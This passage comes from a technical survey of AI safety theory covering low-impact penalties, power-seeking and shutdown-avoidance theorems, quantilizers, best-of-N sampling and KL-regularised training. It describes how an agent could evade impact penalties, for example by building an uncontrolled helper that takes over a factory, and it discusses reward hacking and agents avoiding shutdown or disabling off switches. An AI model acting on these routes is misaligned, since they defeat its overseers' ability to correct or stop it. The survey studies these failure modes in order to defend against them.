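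Later work has taken different approaches. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also studied side effects in SafeLife and emphasized how hard it is to define a measure of them that works in many settings. Turner's thesis treats the problem as a game in which a person reveals the goal only later, and until then the machine maximizes its average performance over a range of plausible goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces attainable values with arbitrary scores and adjusts λ while the system runs. This gives statistical guarantees about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but somebody still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

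### How an agent could have a large impact without a penalty

Designers measure change against a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gets a penalty when the hands of a clock move. In the gridworlds, an agent with this baseline blocked the pallet to keep things as they had been. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to offset. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. An agent with this baseline collected its reward for rescuing the vase and then put it back on the belt.

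Turner and his coauthors therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that rescuing the vase counts once. But suppose the robot turns on a tap and the floor begins to flood. From then on, doing nothing would let the flood continue, so the same penalty that stops the robot from breaking the vase also discourages it from turning off the tap.

Turning the tap on may also incur almost no penalty, because its effects come later. The formula assumes that after one step the agent does its best at each auxiliary goal, and an agent that wanted a dry floor would turn the tap off at once. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that shuts down unless it disables its switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is staying on and the discount factor is 0.996. The agent's attainable value is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 if it disables the switch immediately, and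 still 249 if it waits one step, because it could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is the difference, 1, although shutdown would reduce the agent's attainable value by 250. This is why the agent without a model failed the off-switch test. The agent that passed compared taking an action and then idling for several steps with idling throughout. That comparison requires a good model of the world and misses any effect that appears after the simulated steps.

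Doing nothing also has to be possible and reasonably safe, and in some environments it isn't. For example, a self-driving car that stops steering on a highway does not have a low impact.

Helper agents are a more fundamental problem, because the formula covers only what the agent itself could attain. Suppose the factory robot builds a second robot. If the second robot obeys it, the first robot can attain more than before and gets a penalty. But the first robot could instead build a helper that takes no orders, takes over the factory, and keeps the first robot able to attain exactly what it could have attained if it had done nothing. Every difference in the formula is then zero, even though the factory has changed completely. The robots in the gridworld and SafeLife experiments couldn't build such a helper, so their good behavior doesn't show that a more capable agent wouldn't build one.

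The penalty may also miss harm to people for a simpler reason. Reading a worker's private messages aloud may not change how well the robot could clean floors or paint parts. But installing better lights might help with many goals and so incur a large penalty.

The SafeLife paper, which Turner coauthored, warned developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty." Turner wrote in his thesis that he had no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

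### Formal power

In the power-seeking theorems, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)] over many reward functions R,

where V(s) is the highest total discounted reward that an agent could expect from s onward. They subtract R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

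Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In an off state, the agent receives that state's reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. If it can choose which of two states to stay in, it gets the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. With three states, the average is 3/4. Power in this sense grows with the number of options, but each additional option adds less.

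Formal power and the low-impact penalty are closely related but not interchangeable. If an action raises the agent's attainable value by 3 on one goal and lowers it by 3 on another, the average attainable value doesn't change, but the penalty is based on the average size of the changes, which is 3. An action can't change the average by more than the average size of the changes, so an agent with a small penalty gains little average attainable value over its auxiliary goals at that step. Small gains can still add up over many steps.

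The main theorem applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, and it compares sets of states or cycles in which the agent could end up. If one set contains a relabeled copy of another, then at least as many shufflings of any reward function favor ending up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so such agents tend to avoid it whenever they could end up in several other places.

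If shutdown is one of four end states that are equally easy to reach, and all four rewards come from the same distribution, then shutdown is the best of the four in a quarter of cases. With a thousand end states, it is the best in one case in a thousand. In Pac-Man, a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of end states, whereas being caught by a ghost leads to just one. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score. The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the shufflings favor avoiding shutdown. The more exact fractions require the assumption that the rewards come from the same distribution.

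*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent be optimal. The agent can follow any decision rule that someone can redirect by changing a setting. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. A rule that chooses A at every setting falls outside the theorem. Turner notes in his thesis that useful training processes can often be redirected, which makes the result more relevant to real systems. But developers redirect a process because they want a particular result, and counting the settings that lead to B doesn't show which setting they will choose.

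Formal power also differs from power in the ordinary sense. One difference is that the formal definition assumes the agent always finds the best sequence of actions. Some sequence of actions would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, so the definition counts winning the lottery as within your power, though nobody would ordinarily say that. Turner and colleagues point out this problem in an appendix and offer a version of the definition based on the best policy the agent knows.

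Another difference is that agents do not always go where formal power is highest. In one of the paper's examples, the agent can move to a state with power 3/4 or to one with power 2/3, and the lower-power state is the better choice for two-thirds of reward functions. Similarly, a small airport with a direct flight to the right city may suit a traveler better than a large one with many connections. This means the theorems are not true simply by definition, but it also makes formal power an imperfect guide to what an optimal agent will do.

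An agent can also have power in the formal sense without having power over anyone. Thorstad observes that the theorems are equally compatible with an agent that puts itself in the best position to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In his thesis, Turner goes much further than the cautious original paper, writing that the theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction", because most possible goals conflict with ours. This treats a count of possible goals as a forecast of the goals agents will have.

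### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a closed region of harmless states, and the same kind of count then leads to the opposite conclusion. Every state in Dreamland leads to every other in one step. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and there are three other end states. If all the rewards come from the same distribution, the best of the 100 states is in Dreamland 97 percent of the time. With a single off state and the same three others, the off state would be best only 25 percent of the time. If Dreamland contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, then by a related theorem entering it is favored at any discount rate, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an unlimited horizon.

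Thorstad's dilemma is that defenders of the theorem must either accept that most agents would enter Dreamland or stop predicting behavior by counting options. Defenders who accept that most agents would enter can still deny that Dreamland is an easy fix. An agent that enters at the first opportunity does no useful work, and the shutdown problem requires an agent that works until somebody asks it to stop. Designers could open Dreamland only after a request, but most goals would then give the agent a reason to provoke the request. Soares and colleagues found the same problem when they made shutdown too valuable to the agent. Dreamland would also have to run on a real computer, which people could unplug. Nobody can interrupt Dreamland in Thorstad's model, but a real agent that wanted to count sheep forever would have a reason to stop people from reaching the plug.

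Defenders who reject the prediction about Dreamland can still count the differences that an agent is likely to care about. If its goals concern the outside world, all 97 states in Dreamland are worth the same and count as one, and Dreamland is again the best choice in only a quarter of cases. This is sensible, but it requires an assumption about what the agent values, which the theorem doesn't provide. Thorstad's dilemma therefore succeeds against anyone who claims to predict shutdown avoidance while knowing nothing about an agent's goals, but not against someone who limits the prediction to agents with a particular kind of goal and can show that training produces such agents.

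### Weaker claims about power

Gallow's analysis of Sia, the agent with random desires, partly matches the theorems, since Sia leans toward choices that give her more options later. But as Thorstad reports, Gallow doubts that this would lead Sia to disempower humanity. Doing so might reduce her options by leaving her fewer agents to interact with. A bias toward keeping options also differs from a bias toward making them as secure as possible.

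*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) argues that there is still some truth in the idea that agents seek power. Tarsney assumes only that an agent maximizes the expected utility of a final outcome, not that it collects rewards at every step. The agent's goals are random, with no outcome favored in advance and no goal ruled out except complete indifference. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). Tarsney defines "wide" in four ways and proves how such an agent would choose under each definition.

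| The more powerful position offers | The agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | With a probability above 1/2 |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to spare in every direction | With probability 1 |
| A relabeled copy of every lottery the other offers, and more | With a probability of at least 1/2 |
| A relabeled copy of every lottery the other offers, with room to spare in every direction | With a probability above 1/2 |

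Survival roughly fits the first definition. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything. A surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Under the second definition, an agent would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance at the more powerful position.

The first two definitions avoid the Dreamland problem. Dreamland's outcomes are different from those in the world outside, not the same ones plus extras, so neither position counts as more powerful. The problem returns with the third definition because it allows relabeling. A large enough Dreamland contains a relabeled copy of the other options, so the agent is at least as likely to enter it as to stay out.

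But the first two definitions rarely apply, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Which position gives an agent more useful power can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome (utility 0 for that outcome and 1 for the others) has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome (utility 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others) has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first position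 and 1/2 in the second.

This matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected utility maximizer would find that tempting, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would sacrifice too much. If AI agents instead live in a world with many competing powers, as people do, Tarsney expects power-seeking to be harder to predict. He doesn't claim that real AI agents' goals will be close to random, and he leaves open whether they will be well aligned with ours.

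### Comparing the two terms

Neither formal definition includes other people, though large impact and great power are worrying mostly because of how they affect other people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who all like the same toppings but are so deferential that they would accept whatever any one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order in his sense, yet nobody has taken power from anyone else. Similarly, an agent can have a low impact according to the penalty while a helper it built takes over the factory.

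This gap matters more for the low-impact method because an agent trained with the penalty looks for actions that earn a high reward and a low penalty. A more capable agent is more likely to find actions that have a large impact despite a low penalty. In SafeLife, researchers could check the penalty against the number of disturbed green cells. Nobody has a comparable measure for a factory, let alone a society.

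By contrast, the agents in the power-seeking theorems maximize reward, not formal power, so they have no reason to exploit flaws in the definition of power. The theorem about shutdown doesn't depend on that definition, because it compares how often different end states are optimal. But the safety case for attainable utility preservation depends entirely on whether a small penalty means little harm.

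But the theorem about shutdown doesn't cover disempowering people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents who care enough about the future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Someone who cites their work as evidence that AI will take over the world relies on the ordinary meaning of "power" as much as a developer who trusts the penalty relies on that of "low impact".

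## Mild optimization: the quantilizer's guarantee and its price

Attainable utility preservation limits how much an agent changes the world, but the agent still searches for the action with the highest score. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find an action that the penalty misjudges. Mild optimization limits the search itself by having the agent look for a good action, not necessarily the best one.

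Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described the best-known design, the quantilizer, in 2015. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her full account, gives the example of an AI that aims only to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Human traders rarely try anything that would crash the market, so an AI that picks at random from the more profitable things they do will probably avoid a crash too. An AI that looks for the most profitable plan may not.

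### The bound and its proof

A quantilizer needs a utility function, a number q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution, a trusted distribution of actions such as human behavior. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it turns into a maximizer restricted to actions in the base distribution.

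Let P(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q, so it must divide their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. An action above the cutoff therefore gets P(a)/q, a discarded action gets 0, and an action right at the cutoff gets something in between. In every case,

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

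Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a).

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions has an expected cost at most 1/q times that of imitating the base distribution. The limit is ten times for the top 10 percent and a hundred times for the top 1 percent.

The bound holds for any utility function, even one written by an enemy. The proof also doesn't require a rational overseer or an agent with accurate beliefs, both of which the off-switch theorem assumes. But it does assume that an action does the same harm no matter who takes it. A trade that is harmless when one person makes it may cause harm when thousands of copies of a program make it in the same second.

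Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most expected utility of any strategy that guarantees a certain bound on expected cost. Suppose the designers know only that the average cost under the base distribution is at most k, and want to guarantee that the agent's expected cost is at most k/q, whichever actions are costly. If a strategy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, all the cost could come from that action, and the guarantee would fail. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore keep to the same limit, Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most utility within that limit by giving the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, until no probability is left.

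This also explains why the agent has to choose at random. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that maximize a weighted sum of utility and similarity to human behavior. Such an agent still picks a single action. If the range of actions is continuous, each has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit to the hidden cost of the one it picks.

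The quantilizer keeps the very top of the ranking, where the strangest plans may be. If designers knew that the danger was there, they could do better by discarding the top. Otherwise, discarding it lowers utility without improving the bound, because an agent that skips the top 0.1 percent and picks from the next 1 percent still makes each of those actions a hundred times as likely.

### Rare disasters and rare breakthroughs

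Suppose a quantilizer chooses among a million equally likely actions, ten of which are catastrophic.

| q | Actions kept | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 1 |

At q = 0.01, the risk is at most 0.001, and it reaches that level if all ten catastrophic actions score highest. At q = 0.00001, the agent keeps only ten actions. These could be the ten catastrophic ones, so the upper bound on the risk is 1. If catastrophic actions are equally common among high-scoring actions and the rest, the risk stays at 0.00001 for every q. The table lists the worst-case risk for each q, and the actual risk may be much lower.

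The same inequality limits the probability of every rare event, including the ones people want. Suppose one of the million actions leads to a cure for a disease. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer finds the cure with probability at most 0.0001. To find it half the time, it would have to keep only two actions, and the other one might be catastrophic. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that people already do well fairly often.

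A quantilizer's safety tax depends heavily on the task. If the scores of the million actions are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best action scores 100 and the top 1 percent average 99.5, so the tax at q = 0.01 is half a point. If the best action instead scores a million and the others are unchanged, the quantilizer's expected score is about 200, more than 99.9 percent below a maximizer's. Few competing developers would accept a tax that large, though they might well accept half a point.

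Taylor suggested reducing the performance lost to safety by requiring low impact only in some restricted domain. The designers would then have to know in advance which domain contains the danger.

### Repeated choices

Even a small risk adds up over repeated choices. If an agent makes a hundred independent choices at q = 0.01, each with a 0.001 risk of catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. A person making the same hundred choices would run a risk of about 0.1 percent.

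The risk can grow much more when harm requires several steps. Suppose the harm takes three specific steps in a row, and people take each step 1% of the time, independently of the others. People then cause the harm once in a million attempts. But if all three steps score highest, an agent that quantilizes each step separately at q = 0.01 is certain to take them all and cause the harm. Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledged.

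The natural remedy is to quantilize complete plans. If the agent ranks three-step plans and picks from the top 1 percent, the bound applies to the plan as a whole, so the risk is at most one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version of this idea in which the agent chooses a whole policy for a Markov decision process instead of a single action.

The remedy also makes the agent less useful. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, and the quality of human work on each step independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks every step from the top 1 percent beats the human average by about 2.67 per step, or 267 in total. Good and bad steps partly cancel out, so the quality of whole projects has a standard deviation of only 10, and an agent that picks from the top 1 percent of projects beats the average by only about 27. Keeping the guarantee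 for the whole project means giving up nine-tenths of the improvement, and the fraction lost grows with the number of steps.

### Choosing the base distribution and q

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who takes an apple at random will probably get a good one without inspecting any. But they also ask where trusted distributions come from.

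Randomness alone does not make a quantilizer safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, in which all outcomes are equally likely. The bound that keeps catastrophes rare under a good base distribution also keeps shutdown rare under a uniform one. For example, if shutdown is one of a thousand equally likely end states, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with a probability of at most 0.1.

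The obvious alternative, human behavior, makes bizarre plans unlikely, but it also includes mistakes and occasional malice, and the designers have to know how often these occur. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one human action in 100,000 is catastrophic, they would need to record about 300,000 actions without a catastrophe. They would also have to recognize actions whose catastrophic effects appear later.

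They need this estimate to set q. Suppose the scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 100, and human actions have an average cost of 0.5 that the scores leave out.

| q | Average score | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The best guarantee comes from q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 brings the guarantee back to what plain imitation offers, and at 0.001 it is far below zero. But designers who look only at the score will see it rise at each lower q in the table. Demski and Garrabrant make the same objection, that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. If the true hidden cost is 5 instead of 0.5, the guarantee at q = 0.1 falls from 90 to 45.

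The bound also assumes that anything the utility function leaves out can only be harmful. Carey examined what happens without this assumption. Suppose half of all human actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so human behavior does no net harm on average. If the utility function ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 1,000 of harm every time. When hidden benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee. If the size of hidden harms is limited, either imitation or plain maximization offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

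### Wrong rewards

Designers often turn to quantilizers because they don't trust the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

They began with a failure result that covers every agent, including quantilizers. If there are no limits on how the reward can be corrupted, any agent's worst-case shortfall from the best achievable reward is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent sees the same thing. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the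 one for baking cakes. Because the agent must behave the same way in both worlds, whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

Everitt and colleagues then assumed that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even so, an agent that reasons carefully about the corruption and then maximizes can do almost as badly as possible, but one that picks at random among the states that appear to give high rewards can do much better. Suppose 200 of 1,000 states give a reward of at least 0.8, and ten others give no reward but appear to give the maximum of 1. A maximizer may settle in one of those ten forever. An agent that picks at random among all the states that appear to give at least 0.8 ends up in a corrupt one with probability 10/210, which is less than 5 percent.

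This works only if high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. It would fail if the agent could take over its own reward channel, because every state the agent visited afterward could be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also concede that, outside toy problems, an agent usually can't stay in any state it chooses.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In the first, a one-legged robot should hop forward but earns reward for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leans until it falls over. In the second, the agent plays pinball and can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In the third, a car should drive out of a valley to a finish line but earns reward for being far to the right. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play, with between 380 and 3,835 recordings per task.

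The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learners on the true objective in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theorem gave a guarantee only for pinball. That guarantee compares worst cases, so quantilizing can still do worse than imitation in an ordinary case. Carey also notes that the trained agents only approximate a true quantilizer.

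### Successors and limited maximizers

Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing actions when it improves itself or builds new agents. It might even build a maximizer, since that could be an excellent way to get a high score.

MIRI replies that people rarely hand their decisions to a maximizer, so a quantilizer with a human base distribution will rarely do so either. This is correct as far as the bound goes. If people do it once in a thousand decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most one time in ten. But people increasingly delegate work to software that optimizes hard, which weakens the reply. The reply also doesn't give the agent a reason to make its successors quantilizers, because the human base distribution only makes one dangerous kind of successor less likely.

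A more mathematical objection is that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer limited to strategies it can specify in log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01 and 16.6 bits for q = 0.00001. Suppose the base distribution consists of random computer programs. A strategy that takes n bits to write down then makes up about 2⁻ⁿ of the distribution, so a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ picks only strategies that score at least as high as that one. Conversely, a maximizer can number a long series of random draws from the base distribution and name one that falls in the top 2⁻ⁿ. Such a draw usually turns up within a few times 2ⁿ draws, so its number takes about n bits to write. Since researchers already doubted that restricting an AI's output would make it safe, a critic who accepts the equivalence has little reason to be impressed by quantilizers.

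The equivalence holds for how well the two agents score, not for how much harm they might do, and only up to a fixed number of additional bits. Each additional bit doubles the factor in the safety bound, so 20 bits would multiply it by about a million. The argument also uses random programs as the base distribution. A dangerous optimizer may have a short program, which would make it fairly likely among random programs but not among things that people do. If the limited maximizer instead chooses the best of 128 draws from human behavior, it uses only seven bits of selection and has a safety bound much like the quantilizer's.

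### Best-of-N sampling

*Quantilization*, an entry on an online forum, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But developers of language models routinely use a closely related method, best-of-N sampling. The model writes N responses to a prompt, a second model, called a reward model, scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

The bound holds because the returned response is one of the N, so its cost can't exceed the total cost of all N. Each response has the base model's expected cost, so the expected cost of best-of-N sampling is at most N times the base model's. N corresponds to 1/q in the quantilizer's bound.

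For a real model, this guarantee is unusually concrete because developers can sample the base distribution directly. Suppose they find that a model reveals a stored password in one in 100,000 responses. Choosing the best of 100 responses raises the rate to at most one in 1,000, however badly the reward model works. Developers still have to assume that users' prompts resemble the ones they tested, that they can recognize a harmful response, and that many responses don't combine to cause harm.

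The base model must also stay the same. Developers often train a model on its own best responses, then repeat the process with the new model. If each new model exactly reproduces the responses that best-of-16 sampling selected, the factor after five rounds is 16⁵, which is more than a million. Multiplying one in 100,000 by that factor gives a bound above 1, which guarantees nothing about a probability.

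Even with a fixed model, the bound is useful only for rare harms. If a model gets half its math problems wrong, the bound at N = 512 allows it to get all of them wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this more ordinary kind of failure in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. As N grows, the system increasingly finds responses that the reward model overrates, and performance eventually falls, which is known as reward hacking. They proved that best-of-N sampling can be optimal under strict conditions if N is chosen well, but that too large an N leads to reward hacking.

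They also proved that no method of choosing among a model's responses can avoid paying for errors in the reward model. Their lower bound on the loss is

¼ × √(C × ε²),

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's responses. C measures coverage, meaning how rarely the base model produces the good responses one hopes to find (a larger C means they are rarer). If the ideal response appears once in 400 attempts, C is 400. With a typical error of ε = 0.05, every method then has some case in which it falls at least 0.25 short of the ideal, on a scale where the best reward might be 1. Here too, rare successes are hard to reach safely.

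Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm that reaches the best possible guarantee, up to constant factors, and doesn't get worse as N increases. It keeps its choices close to the base model's distribution. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative because it penalizes good unusual responses along with bad ones. Their method subtracts a penalty from the score of each response that looks unfamiliar. To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The penalty grows with the network's prediction error on a new response.

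They tested the method on a small language model with 3 billion parameters, using school math problems (GSM8K), harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
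| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On BBH-Hard, choosing among 512 responses with the reward model alone left the language model almost unable to answer correctly. The penalty prevented much of the damage, even though Yu and colleagues had trained it only on GSM8K. Caution therefore improved performance in this experiment, so the safety tax was negative. But on both of the other benchmarks the penalty worked best without the reward model, which suggests that the reward model was of little use there. Huang and colleagues have the stronger guarantee, because Yu and colleagues proved that their method beats ordinary best-of-N sampling only in a simplified linear setting and under assumptions they call somewhat strong.

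### Staying close to an imitator

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from a base model trained to predict human text. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model's actions are under the trained model than under the base model. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, from its base distribution.

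A limit on the KL divergence is much weaker than a quantilizer's limit on the probability of each action. In the example with a million actions, an agent could choose one of the ten catastrophic actions 45 percent of the time, imitate the base distribution otherwise, and have a divergence of only about 6.5 bits. The quantilizer's risk of choosing a catastrophic action was at most 0.1 percent.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a problem that affects both methods. Designers trust people, but the base model only imitates them, and staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people. Suppose nobody would ever take some action, but the imitator can't rule this out and gives the action a probability of 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 could then take it every time. Its expected cost would be within the bound calculated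 from the imitator, even though the action's expected cost under human behavior is zero because people never take it.

Their main theorem shows why an ideal imitator would leave such openings. The imitator considers every program that might explain human behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program has a counterpart that behaves identically until some new kind of event happens and then maximizes reward. No past data can distinguish the two, because the event has never happened. The counterpart is only slightly longer, so the imitator still gives it some weight. If it is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth as much weight as the original. An agent that optimizes for reward can wait for the event and then exploit that small probability.

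More data hardly helps. It rules out simple events that have already occurred, but Cohen and colleagues prove that new simple events keep occurring. Developers of self-driving cars have likewise kept encountering unprecedented road conditions.

Hutter, who helped prove this result, had also argued alongside Cohen that imitation learning is probably safe. The two positions are compatible because an imitator rarely does things to which it assigns a low probability, until optimization makes them common. A quantilizer limits this effect better than the KL penalty does. At q = 0.01, it would follow a program with a millionth of the weight at most one time in 10,000. But no one knows how much weight a real language model gives to such behavior, and the theorem concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run.

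Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. But they found that Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, tended not to rule out simple behaviors in its predictions, and that an agent trained with a KL penalty toward it exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. It supports their claim that an optimizer will exploit an imitator's uncertainty, but doesn't establish that the behavior the optimizer finds will be dangerous.

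Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what a person would do, instead of spreading its probability over everything it can't rule out. An agent tied to this imitator would avoid actions that a person might not take. In theory this closes the gap, but people would have to be available to answer whenever something new happened. The ideal version is also too demanding to compute, and they write that they lack the tools to test it.

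## What trained systems add

Nobody could build Cohen and colleagues' ideal imitator, and many of the agents in the other proofs are nearly as impractical. Developers train a network until it behaves well enough rather than choosing an agent by its definition, and many different agents would pass the same training. Researchers have used theorems to try to predict which kind training will produce, and they have begun to measure this in experiments.

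### Goals that fit the training data

Turner and colleagues counted shufflings of every possible reward function, including ones that no sensible training would produce. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár count only the "training-compatible goal set", the reward functions under which the agent's trained behavior is optimal in every state it visited during training. This set can still be very large, because its reward functions may differ on states the agent has never seen. The video game agent that ran past the coin had learned a goal from such a set. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had earned the same rewards until researchers moved the coin.

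Krakovna and Kramár then place the trained agent in a new state. One action shuts it down permanently, and the others lead to more states it has never seen. Some of those states are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them. The agent collects the reward for being off only once, unlike the warehouse robot, which would have collected it forever.

Suppose a delivery robot enters an unfamiliar building, where it can shut down or go to any of nine rooms and stay there. It has a discount factor of 0.9 and has learned a reward function that gives 10 for being off and 0.5 for each step in the mail room. Shutting down is worth 10 and the mail room is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 5, so if the other rooms are no better, the robot shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.5 and the mail room is worth 100, so the robot stays on. The robot never visited either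 place in training, so both reward functions fit its training equally well. The same swap works for the other eight rooms, so each reward function that favors shutdown has nine counterparts that favor staying on.

In general, if the agent can reach n recurrent states and cares enough about the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. For the nine rooms, that is at least 90 percent. The counting step comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

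Krakovna and Kramár turn this share into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to select each goal in the set. They present this as a simplification and would like later work to relax it, along with their assumptions that the agent learns a goal at all, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't get from the new state to any state it knows from training. The assumption about negative rewards matters because a robot that got a negative reward in every room might do best to switch itself off.

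Thorstad disputes the assumption of equal likelihood. In his example, you come across an unattended pet albino snake. You have never been in this situation, but you would walk away because you have learned not to steal. Under the assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would still be as likely to steal the albino snake as to leave it. Thorstad argues that current models instead learn to recognize features such as theft and danger, and that they apply what they have learned to new cases with high though imperfect reliability.

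The objection blocks the swap in the theorem's proof. The proof lets a reward function give each new state any number, whatever it gives the familiar ones. But if the robot's rewards depend on features, such as whether somebody has asked it to stop, changing the reward for a new state also changes the rewards for training states with the same features, and the altered goal may no longer fit the training data. Krakovna and Kramár describe a goal as a set of favored and disfavored features before they simplify it to a reward function, so their informal picture is closer to Thorstad's than their theorem is.

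This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast for language models, but it doesn't show that models generalize as their developers intended. The video game agent also generalized, but it had learned to go to the end of the level and kept going there when the coin was elsewhere. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more could make models safer. He correctly points out that this is a separate argument, which the theorem doesn't support.

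On the safety side, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) analyzes how stable the behavior of trained policies is when they go to a shutdown state they could have avoided. If shutting down is worth 10 to an agent and its best alternative is worth 8, moving it to a new building that changes each value by less than 1 can't reverse the choice, but if both are worth 10, even the slightest change can. This reasoning applies only if the new situation resembles the old one, whereas Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent can't reach anything familiar. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the model, its training and its task, so neither theorem gives a general forecast.

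### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

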